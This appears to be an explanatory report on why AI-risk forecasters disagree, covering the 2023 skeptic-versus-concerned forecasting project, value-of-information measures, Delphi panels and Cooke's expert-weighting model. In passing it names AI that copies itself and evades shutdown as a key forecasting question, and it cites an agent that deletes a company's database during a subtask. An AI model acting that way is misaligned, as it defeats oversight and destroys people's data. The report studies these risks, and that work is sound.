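| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / skeptical) | Concerned risk if it happens / if not | Skeptical risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.10% |
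| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous open mathematics problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

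For each group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would learn most from whether the five alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, changed theirs. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about these researchers said the result would not change their views at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think that participants saw a respected colleague's change of mind as a sign of convincing new evidence, rather than planning to follow the crowd. That is plausible, and it means each camp expects good evidence to persuade its own experts first.

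Some popular topics turned out to be weak cruxes. The median person in each group would learn nothing from whether the US economy grows by 4% a year, whether the government requires AI testing before release, or whether AI risk becomes a partisan issue.

### Value of discrimination

A question can matter to both people in a pair and still leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination, or VOD, measures how much closer two people expect to be once the answer is known. The institute measures the disagreement between two forecasts a and b by adding the divergence in each direction:

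D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a)

VOD = D now − [c × D if C happens + (1 − c) × D if it does not]

The institute calculates c, a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C, by taking the geometric mean of their odds. The two people should end up closer together if VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative.

An invented example in the report illustrates a strong crux. Alice is 99% sure that human-level AI is coming and puts the risk of doom at 60%. Bob thinks human-level AI has a 1% chance of arriving. He agrees that the risk of doom would be 60% if it arrived, but puts the risk at 0.4% if it doesn't, for an overall risk of 1%. Their disagreement is about 1.28 now, would fall to zero if human-level AI arrived, and would rise to about 1.5 if it did not. The compromise probability is 50%, so VOD is about 0.52, or 40% of the disagreement. The crux works because Alice and Bob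 agree about what human-level AI would mean and disagree only about whether it is coming.

### Why the best shared crux closes so little of the gap

The best shared crux among the questions resolving by 2030 was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Counting its quick and detailed versions together, it was the strongest convergent question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. The next best question was the strongest for seven pairs.

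The institute illustrates the effect with the median pair, whom it calls Blake and Yael. Blake, a skeptic, puts the risk at 0.20% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael rises to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, and the gap grows to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael falls to 19.4%, Blake hardly moves, and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. With a compromise probability of 22% that evaluators find the abilities, the expected disagreement on the institute's measure drops by 5.35%.

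Rosenberg and colleagues convert this into a fall from 22.7 to 21.5 points. They seem to have reached 21.5 by taking 5.35% off 22.7. Weighting the two possible distances directly gives 21.7, a fall of one point. Either way, Blake and Yael would still be more than 21 points apart in 2030, and most of the expected movement comes from Yael becoming less concerned if nothing alarming turns up.

Part of the reason is that someone's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts she expects to hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. A skeptic at 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to ever going above 1%, since a 10% chance of being at 1% already accounts for her whole 0.1%. One skeptic in the project had a forecast of one in a hundred million when he remarked on a call that events in the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing his mind, almost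 certainly upward. He then realized this meant his forecast was too low, and multiplied it by ten. His final forecast was one in a million.

The forecast also runs for seventy years after 2030, and events in its first seven years are only limited evidence about the rest. The camps disagree both about whether the dangerous abilities will appear and about what they would mean, whereas Alice and Bob disagreed only about what would happen. In the table above, the two groups' medians would still differ by a factor of 25 if evaluators reported the abilities and by about 230 if they did not.

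Participants did not predict their own changes of mind very reliably either. On a question about two escalating AI disasters, the concerned group's median risk if the disasters happened was 37% when members spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour, so the same event went from a sign of danger to a sign of safety. Concerned participants also expected specific AI policies to change their forecasts little, yet three of them cited political reactions when they lowered their forecasts that spring. The low values of information may therefore reflect poor foresight about changes of mind as well as stubbornness.

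### A crux that events have now reached

One question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium Prize problem, was proved with AI in November 2026. Under the institute's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers must still decide whether the key steps came from prompting an AI.

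Neither camp had expected the mathematical result. The median skeptic gave it a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%, so the skeptics came closer. By their own forecasts, it should hardly matter to the main question. The median skeptic would be at 0.12% rather than 0.10%, and the median concerned participant at 20% rather than 23.8%. By the institute's measure, the pair would even move slightly further apart. The camps' forecasts therefore gave someone combining them no reason to expect that such a spectacular result would bring the camps together.

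The Forecasting Research Institute did not ask about several surprises happening together, which could have a larger effect than the separate answers suggest. Most of the other questions run until 2030. Much will depend on how the questions are worded, since one skeptic noted that a model might only barely pass the METR test. On LessWrong, where the institute also posted its summary, a reader objected that one of the criteria would be much harder than the rest for models that need specialized hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers.

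### What the camps expect in the longer run

Both groups expect very capable AI. The median skeptic put the chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 at 90%, and the median concerned participant put it at 88%. The groups differ on whether and when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven skeptics answering never.

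The skeptics gave several reasons for the long delay. They expect some important tasks to keep needing people, as the last few percent of driving has, and they expect robots to lag behind software. They also think society may choose not to use powerful AI widely. They gave this a 20% chance by 2100, while the concerned group gave it 4%.

At a participant's suggestion, the institute then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including human extinction by any AI-related route, a halving of the population, and median human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale because of AI misuse, misalignment or accidents.

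| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Subtracting the last row from 100% gives the figures the paper highlights, a 40% chance of a bad outcome over a thousand years for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The figures for the separate periods do not add up to these totals because they are medians. The paper presents the totals as evidence that the camps agree more over long horizons, since the concerned group expects trouble soon and the skeptics spread the risk over centuries.

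Widening the set of outcomes narrows the gap between the camps more than extending the time horizon does. Before 2100, the camps' medians differ by a factor of 167 for existential catastrophe but only 4.6 for the wider set of outcomes. Extending the period to a thousand years lowers the second factor to 1.3. Most of the skeptics' 7.6% for the wider set before 2100 seems to come from worlds where AI makes life miserable without killing everyone, because their medians for the two well-being outcomes were 4% and 2.5%. For a policymaker who also cares about those worlds, the camps therefore disagree much less than they do about existential catastrophe.

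The camps are still far apart on extinction itself. The concerned camp's median probability that AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 is 12%, and the skeptical camp's is 0.02%.

### Different starting points

Many of the arguments were about how to reason rather than about AI. Skeptics expected change to be gradual and argued that predictions built on theory tend to fail. Concerned participants started from the many large mammals that died out when humans, a more intelligent species, spread to new continents. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim is that AI will wipe out humans, who have existed for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans will go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

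One concerned participant described the difference as "default-success" against "default-failure". Suppose that five uncertain things matter and each is a coin flip. If all five must go wrong for humanity to die out, the risk of extinction is 1/32, or about 3%, but if all five must go right for humanity to survive, the risk is 31/32, or about 97%. Two people could agree on all five probabilities and still give opposite forecasts, because they disagree about whether extinction or survival requires the chain of five events.

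The researchers also concluded that the concerned group puts more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum questioned whether this was a general difference in outlook. One said it could be special pleading unless concerned people reason the same way on other subjects. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain it step by step, while a skeptic can point to the past. A third replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that their failure to persuade people with good forecasting records should count against them.

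All three have a point, and the project's results can't distinguish between them because the project covered only one topic. It would help to know whether the same people also trust long arguments in, say, economics or climate policy. If the concerned group does, its confidence would look like a general habit, and someone could check that habit's track record.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

If the camps mainly differ in how they expect the world to work, their public arguments should show it. In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for this pattern in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers. Two language models independently broke down each guest's remarks on AI risk into conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the speaker left unstated, and a third model merged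 their work.

The researchers then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one from a different speaker. Of the 9,182 pairs, the models judged 7,526 to be in direct conflict. For these pairs the models looked for the root disagreements, meaning the ones that would remain even if the others were settled. Koçak and colleagues compared the types of root disagreement with how often speakers used each type of premise:

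| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is or was the case | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The small remainder concerns definitions. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, are at opposite ends of the P(doom) range, but both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world full of well-behaved AIs could recover from a catastrophic failure.

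Koçak and colleagues say that the 2023 project also concluded that the conflict is about mechanisms and forecasts rather than morals. The two studies are compatible, but the project did not test this, because none of the institute's four explanations concerned moral values. The podcast study drew on guests of one show, who are not a sample of experts, and the arguments people make in public may not be the reasons for their beliefs. Two human reviewers checked how well the models extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of 200, but at that stage they did not check how the models classified disagreements. The boundary between types of disagreement is also blurry. For example, the models classified as factual a dispute over whether countermeasures for past technologies are a guide to risks that nobody can recover from, but this is closer to a dispute about which history is relevant.

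The study provides a small test of whether the concerned camp relies on longer arguments. Pessimistic conclusions rested on 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is real but amounts to less than half a premise, and the count covers all AI topics, not just extinction. Optimists also build multi-step arguments, so the camps seem to differ more in which steps they believe than in how many they use.

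*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) also gives recent evidence on whether structured discussion changes people's views. It reports a survey of an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the five researchers named in the concerned group's favorite crux, gave a 13-minute talk on why superhuman AI threatens extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

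Eighty-nine people answered both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and their average confidence rose too. Nine of the fifteen who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Discussion seems to change the views of newcomers but not of people with settled views, which fits the 2023 result.

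The comparison supports only limited conclusions. The audience came to hear about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was already worried, so the study contains no skeptical camp. Audience members were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a high risk may feel some pressure to agree. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't eliminate it.

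### Objections to the 2023 result

Each side had only eleven people, so the institute tested how much their rankings of questions depended on chance. It drew thousands of simulated groups for each side by picking repeatedly from the same eleven people. For the concerned group, the alignment-researcher question stayed near the top almost every time. For the skeptics, the question about superforecasters ranked above each other question in about three-quarters of the draws, and the order of the weaker questions was mostly due to chance. The failure to converge doesn't depend on these rankings. It would take several large shifts among the 22 people to bring the medians together, and the largest single shift was from 60% to 30%.

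The selection of participants is a more serious problem. The institute chose the skeptics because they had forecast below 1% in a tournament that had already given them months to read the case for AI risk. This excluded anyone the case had persuaded, so the skeptics who took part were known to be hard to persuade. Skeptics new to the arguments would probably have changed their minds more. The concerned participants came largely through recommendations from the foundation that paid for the work, and they spent well under half as many hours on it as the skeptics did. The results are good evidence about committed members of each camp but weaker evidence about everyone between them.

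Social pressure could have pushed participants toward agreement or further apart. One skeptic doubled his forecast because most other people's were higher, citing the wisdom of crowds. But the institute had sorted everyone into teams labeled by opinion, which gives people a side to defend, and moderators stepped in a few times when exchanges turned combative. Anonymous rounds of judgment remove some of this pressure, but they also leave out the face-to-face calls in which participants had to explain an opponent's view.

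### What a failure to converge means for combining

As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same prior (the probability they hold before seeing the evidence) must end up with the same probability if their final probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge among them. The 22 participants saw one another's forecasts and reasons for eight weeks and still disagreed, so at least one of Aumann's conditions must fail. Two probably do, because the groups had different priors and each doubted the other's reasoning.

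This does not make either group irrational, since probability theory doesn't require people to share a prior. But evidence that both camps interpret the same way leaves the concerned camp's odds at 208 times the skeptical camp's. Only evidence they interpret differently can narrow that ratio. An example is a METR finding that would raise the median skeptic's risk estimate tenfold and leave the median concerned participant's unchanged.

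Combining forecasts works best when each person has information the others lack. Here the two groups had already shared most of what they knew, so an average of 20% and 0.12% mainly blends two starting points. Whoever chooses the weights is deciding how far to trust a chain of reasoning about something that has never happened, and should say so. More of the same discussion is unlikely to remove the need for that decision, since the eight weeks closed about 8% of the gap in log-odds, and part of that came from the news about GPT-4.

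The conditional forecasts are still useful. A policymaker can record now that the median skeptic would rise to 1% if evaluators found that AI systems can copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown, and that the median concerned participant would drop only to about 23% if evaluators found no such abilities by 2030. Once the result is known, she can update each camp's number separately, using figures its members gave in advance.

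## Running Delphi rounds

The 22 participants in the 2023 project debated openly, on video calls and under team labels. In the Delphi method, a facilitator instead collects each person's answer privately, shows everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and lets people revise. The rounds can bring answers closer together and document the disagreements that remain. For camps as divided as these, the evidence better supports using the rounds to document disagreement.

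The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In an early trial, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* that they sought "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group.

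The Delphi method is meant to avoid the usual faults of meetings. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three: the person who talks most sways the group, much of the talk is irrelevant to the problem, and people feel pressure to conform.

### The procedure

1. The facilitator sends every panelist the same definitions, deadline and background facts. RAND researchers found that supplying relevant facts improved answers, but whoever picks the facts can tilt the panel. With two camps, members of both should approve the briefing.
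2. Each panelist privately gives a number and written reasons.
3. The facilitator sends back the distribution of answers and the reasons, without names. Because the experts never meet, they depend on the facilitator to pass on whatever matters, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out.
4. Panelists revise their answers or keep them, and again explain why.
5. The facilitator repeats the feedback and revision until a stopping rule applies. Skulmoski et al. (2007) list three possible rules: stop at consensus, when the answers yield nothing new, or when panelists have exchanged enough information.

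Consensus is a poor stopping rule for a divided panel because it keeps the rounds going until the holdouts give in or leave. It is safer to fix the number of rounds in advance, or to stop when panelists' written reasons no longer contain anything new.

The feedback also needs care. If the 22 people in the 2023 project had formed one Delphi panel with their final forecasts, the panel's median would have been 2.2%, halfway between the most worried skeptic and the least worried concerned participant. No one gave that forecast, and it depends on those two answers alone. Reporting it to the panel as "the group's answer" would invite the typical skeptic to multiply their estimate by 18 and the typical concerned participant to divide theirs by nine.

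RAND's rule for collecting reasons would also miss the main dispute. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires. The facilitator finds the interquartile range, which is the middle half of the answers, and anyone outside it must defend or reconsider their answer. In the panel of 22, that range would run roughly from 0.12% to 20%, the two camps' medians. The facilitator would therefore question only the most extreme members of each camp, and would not ask the typical skeptic or the typical concerned participant for their reasons.

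### Two variants for divided panels

Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol, named for its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Panelists answer privately, usually giving a lowest and highest plausible value and a best guess. They then see the anonymous answers and discuss the differences with a facilitator before answering privately again. The facilitator averages the second answers and doesn't push for agreement. The discussion is mainly for sharing evidence and finding out whether people have read the question differently.

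Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi around 1970 for questions on which informed people have lasting disagreements. The organizer recruits opponents and uses the rounds to draw out the strongest case for each position. Panelists rate options and arguments, for example on importance and feasibility. The organizer then reports the different positions and which premises each side accepts, rather than a single number.

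Someone studying AI risk could use IDEA rounds for narrow questions that new facts can still settle, such as whether evaluators will find by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown. They could use a policy Delphi for questions where the camps have already heard each other's main arguments, such as the chance of extinction by 2100.

### Is Delphi more accurate than a simple average?

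Researchers can test whether Delphi rounds improve accuracy only on questions whose answers they can check. Dalkey reports ten RAND experiments from 1968, in which 14 groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made the groups' estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, compared Delphi with "statistical groups", whose members answer separately without seeing one another's answers. Delphi did better in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, it did better in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods, and they warned that laboratory versions differ from the method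 its inventors conceived. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, also concludes that Delphi beats unstructured groups, but notes that extra rounds cost more and lose more participants.

These results carry over poorly to AI risk. On an almanac question, some people in the group know part of the answer. Dalkey found that how far people moved between rounds depended on how far their first answer was from both the group's median and the truth. If the people nearest the truth tend to hold firm while others move, the median will drift toward the truth. Nobody has such partial knowledge about extinction by 2100, so a panelist who holds firm may simply be confident.

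There is very little evidence on how accurate Delphi is for long-range forecasts. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) recommends Delphi rounds to AI developers, for instance to forecast before training whether a model will develop dangerous abilities. But it identifies only one study of the method's long-term accuracy and warns against taking the results at face value. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which RAND itself published, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. The experiments that Rowe and Wright reviewed answer part of his criticism, but only for questions that researchers could score.

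Dalkey's case for group judgment assumes that nobody can tell the experts apart, which isn't true of divided camps. He shows that a group's median is always at least as close to the truth as half of its members are. This holds for a split panel too, but the median can still be far off. If the skeptics' 0.12% were exactly right, the median of 2.2% would be closer than every concerned participant's forecast and still 18 times too high. Dalkey also expected two panels to agree only if organizers picked members at random and opinion in the field was not too lopsided, and he doubted that anyone picks small advisory groups at random.

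Norman Dalkey divided the inputs to decisions into knowledge, opinion and speculation, and thought Delphi suited opinion. He found it hard to say how useful "refined speculation" would be to a decision-maker. A forecast of extinction in 2100 is close to speculation, at least for the parts that no experiment or track record bears on.

### Drifting to the middle

Answers nearly always converge over Delphi rounds. In Dalkey (1968), *Experiments in Group Prediction*, the spread shrank with every round in most cases. Convergence alone is therefore weak evidence that experts have persuaded each other, because people may change their answers just from seeing everyone else's.

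Suppose that after each round of feedback, both camps move a third of the way toward the midpoint between them, measured in log-odds, and that nobody offers a new fact or argument:

| | Concerned camp | Skeptical camp | Ratio | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 10.1% |
| Round 2 | 9.3% | 0.29% | 32 | 4.8% |
| Round 3 | 5.4% | 0.53% | 10 | 2.9% |

The gap shrinks from a factor of 167 to a factor of 10, and the average falls by more than two-thirds, although the panel has learned nothing about AI. Someone who saw only the third round would conclude that the experts broadly agree on a risk of around 3%.

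Panelists can reasonably move toward other people's answers, since a well-informed colleague's estimate is evidence. But the first-round answers already contain that evidence, and an analyst can combine them without further rounds. The midpoint in this example is 1.7% in every round. Later rounds add information only if panelists change their answers because of what others wrote, rather than because of the number beside it.

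### The 2026 study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi on AI risk, run in September, October and November 2025. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to the field.

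The team emailed people in its own database and asked participants to nominate colleagues, which led to 826 invitations and 163 completed surveys (20%). Other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form, and the response rate for these channels cannot be calculated. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts.

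The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI pursuing its own goals, and experts rated only those they said they knew about. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this once assuming that organizations and governments take no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures.

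In later rounds, panelists saw histograms of the answers, other experts' anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of those comments. They sometimes engaged with each other's arguments. For example, the summary on misaligned AI included some experts' view that AI has no true goals. One panelist replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while completing a subtask is pursuing a goal in the sense that matters.

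A harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in any of ten areas. Examples were more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, and the global collapse of democracy. The results are panel means:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
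| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design and hacking that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure. Eighteen of the 24 risks had a mean of at least 10%, and none fell below 5% even with pragmatic measures.

The 21.5% estimate is for a far smaller disaster and a much earlier deadline than the concerned camp's 20%, so the two similar figures aren't directly comparable. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments gave only a 0.01% to 0.35% probability of an event killing some 800 million people by 2030.

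Panelists also read the scale differently. One expert spread the $100 billion over five years and wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already far exceed $20 billion a year, so by their reading the catastrophe had in effect begun. Another pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 and losing a year's work would count as catastrophic even in a flourishing world. A third asked whether to measure harm against a world without AI. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results in a forum post, a reader asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk. Delphi should reduce this kind of confusion, but the panelists made their comments in the second and third rounds.

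The intervals come from repeatedly resampling the panel, so they show how much the mean would vary with a different set of similar experts, not how far apart the experts are. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities rated that risk, even an interval this narrow implies a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. That is more than the mean, so some experts must have given estimates far above 21.5%.

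A mean of 21.5% could come from a panel in which everyone says 21.5%, or from one in which a quarter say 80% and the rest say 2%. The difference matters for what the team recommends. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under most risk-governance frameworks. In the split panel, three-quarters of the experts put the risk well below that threshold.

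Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how much answers changed between rounds. The supplement quotes some panelists who changed their answers and some who didn't. One raised their severity scores for competitive dynamics after reading other comments, because they came to see racing between developers as a source of other severe harms. Another stood by their estimates of the harm from overreliance on AI because lawyers had already filed briefs with invented citations. The team chose these excerpts as illustrations, so counting them wouldn't show how many panelists changed their answers. To save time, the survey also filled in each person's earlier answers automatically, which made it easiest to leave them unchanged.

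Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the tails of the severity distribution. Their typical scores clustered around "substantial" harm, but they differed sharply on how many points to give to catastrophe. They differed more on risks without historical precedents, such as misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and power centralization. The researchers conclude that Delphi reveals these disagreements but doesn't resolve them, and suggest that adversarial collaboration might do better. The 2023 project moved the two camps' medians only slightly, which is a reason not to expect much from adversarial collaboration.

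### Why two camps cannot reach consensus

The experts also used five-point scales to rate who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. Saeri and colleagues declared consensus on a rating when at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (The supplement puts the second threshold at 50%.) They applied no such rule to the probabilities of harm.

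A panel that splits evenly between two different ratings always fails, because no rating can get more than half the answers. Here are three invented panels of 20 experts, all with a median of 3, "moderately vulnerable":

| Answers | Within one point of the median | On the median | Consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert says 2, fifteen say 3, four say 4 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Ten say 2, ten say 4 | 100% | 0% | No |
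| Ten say 1, ten say 5 | 0% | 0% | No |

A reader who sees only the median cannot tell these panels apart, and in two of them no expert chose the median value. The median can also be unstable, since adding one expert to the last panel would move it to 1 or 5, depending on that expert's side.

Without the second threshold, the panel split between 2 and 4 would count as consensus. The captions of the study's consensus charts give only the 90% condition, so it is worth checking the full distribution before relying on a consensus marked in the middle of the scale.

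The rule can also hide a small camp's disagreement. If 18 of 20 experts answer 3 and two answer 5, meaning extreme vulnerability, the panel still has a consensus under the rule. An organizer who recruits mostly from one camp could therefore report consensus on a question that divides the field.

Part of the agreement Saeri and colleagues found comes from the scale itself. About 81% of the items with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). Because the scale stops at 5, an item can have a median of 5 only if more than half the panel answered 5. A median of 5 therefore comes close to guaranteeing that an item meets the second condition, which a median of 3 does not.

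### Checks to run on a divided panel

The most useful check is to plot the whole distribution after every round and keep the first plot in the final report. For very small probabilities, the plot should use log-odds, because forecasts of 0.0001% and 1% both appear near zero on a percentage scale, which hides the wide spread within the skeptical camp. The first-round spread is also informative, since Dalkey found that a group's average error rose in proportion to it.

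The organizer should also report movement separately for each camp. People should be assigned to camps by their first answers and kept there, because a moderate who switches camps changes both camps' figures. The organizer should compare only people who answered in both rounds, since dropout can differ sharply between groups, as it did in the 2022 tournament. If the most stubborn panelists leave, those who remain will seem to have converged even if none of them moved.

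Finally, the organizer should ask for a reason with every change and give panelists a few options to choose from: a new fact, a new argument, a clearer understanding of the question, or the other panelists' numbers. Correcting a misreading is progress, but a change that only follows other people's numbers should not count as evidence that the camps are closer. To measure the effect of seeing those numbers, the organizer could randomly choose half of each camp to see only the written reasons in round two, while the other half also sees the distribution of answers. If the half that sees the distribution moves much further toward the middle, much of the convergence probably comes from panelists following each other's numbers.

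Simulated panels are a cheap way to test the questions first. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had language models play a mediator and five experts with different backgrounds. The simulated panels closely predicted AI agents' success rates on hacking benchmarks and agreed with human panels on most quantities. But the gaps were widest where every panel was least certain, such as in long-range extrapolations, so simulated panels are a poor guide to existential risk by 2100. They were more useful for finding problems with the questions. When a simulated panel consistently differed from human experts on a ransomware question, Lorenz and Fritz traced the gap to ambiguous wording, and the estimates aligned once they clarified it.

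## Weighting experts by their track record

A Delphi panel weights every member equally, regardless of track record. Performance weighting gives more weight to people who have done well on questions whose answers the analyst can check. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, so for AI risk the method depends on whether accuracy on other questions indicates accuracy on extinction.

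### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke set out the best-known version, the "classical model", in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Analysts have since used it to estimate sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, the danger from volcanoes and the amount of illness caused by contaminated food. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) gives the formulas.

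The analyst begins by asking the experts a set of seed questions, whose answers she knows but they don't. For each question, an expert gives three values, which he thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. With 20 questions, the bins would hold about 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers.

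The calibration score measures how surprising her actual counts would be if she were calibrated. Call the share of true values in each bin s₁ to s₄, and the number of questions N:

T = 2N × [s₁ log(s₁/0.05) + s₂ log(s₂/0.45) + s₃ log(s₃/0.45) + s₄ log(s₄/0.05)]

The part in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, extended from the two outcomes in the 2023 project to four. T is zero when the counts match the expected pattern exactly and grows as they depart from it. For a calibrated expert who answers many unrelated questions, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score C is the chance that a draw from this distribution would be at least as large as the T of the expert being scored. A score of 0.83 means that a calibrated expert would do this badly or worse 83% of the time.

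An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving enormously wide ranges, so the model also rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that covers every expert's numbers and the true value, then extends it by 10% at each end. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of that range that the expert's four bins take up, her information score on the question is

I = 0.05 log(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 log(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 log(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 log(0.05/r₄)

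Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 20, 30 and 50 divides the range into bins covering 20%, 10%, 20% and 50% of it, and scores 0.86. One who answers 28, 30 and 34 scores 2.28. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the questions.

An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C reaches a cutoff, and is zero otherwise. Here are three invented experts who answered 20 seed questions. A gives wide ranges like those in the first answer above, B and C give narrow ones like those in the second, and the cutoff is 0.05:

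| Expert | True values in the four bins | T | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 77% |
| B | 3, 6, 8, 3 | 6.4 | 0.09 | 2.28 | 0.21 | 23% |
| C | 5, 5, 6, 4 | 16.4 | 0.0009 | 2.28 | 0.002 | 0% |

B's 90% ranges are a fifth as wide as A's, but six of the 20 true values fell outside them, when two should have. Her information score is 2.7 times A's, but her calibration score is a ninth of A's. Calibration usually decides the weights, as it does here, because calibration scores can vary by a factor of thousands, while information scores vary by a factor of two or three.

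The analyst chooses the cutoff by testing different values. For each one, she averages the experts' distributions with the weights it produces and scores the result on the seed questions as if it were another expert. She keeps the cutoff that gives this virtual expert the highest product of calibration and information. In the example, any cutoff between 0.1 and 0.8 would leave A as the only expert.

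### Do the weights beat equal weights?

Cooke's supporters argue that reputation is a poor guide to accuracy, and past panels support this. In 33 professional panels held after 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had a calibration score below 0.05, and half scored below 0.005. In a few panels where experts ranked one another, those ranked highly tended to perform worse. But 25 of the 33 panels had at least one expert with an acceptable score.

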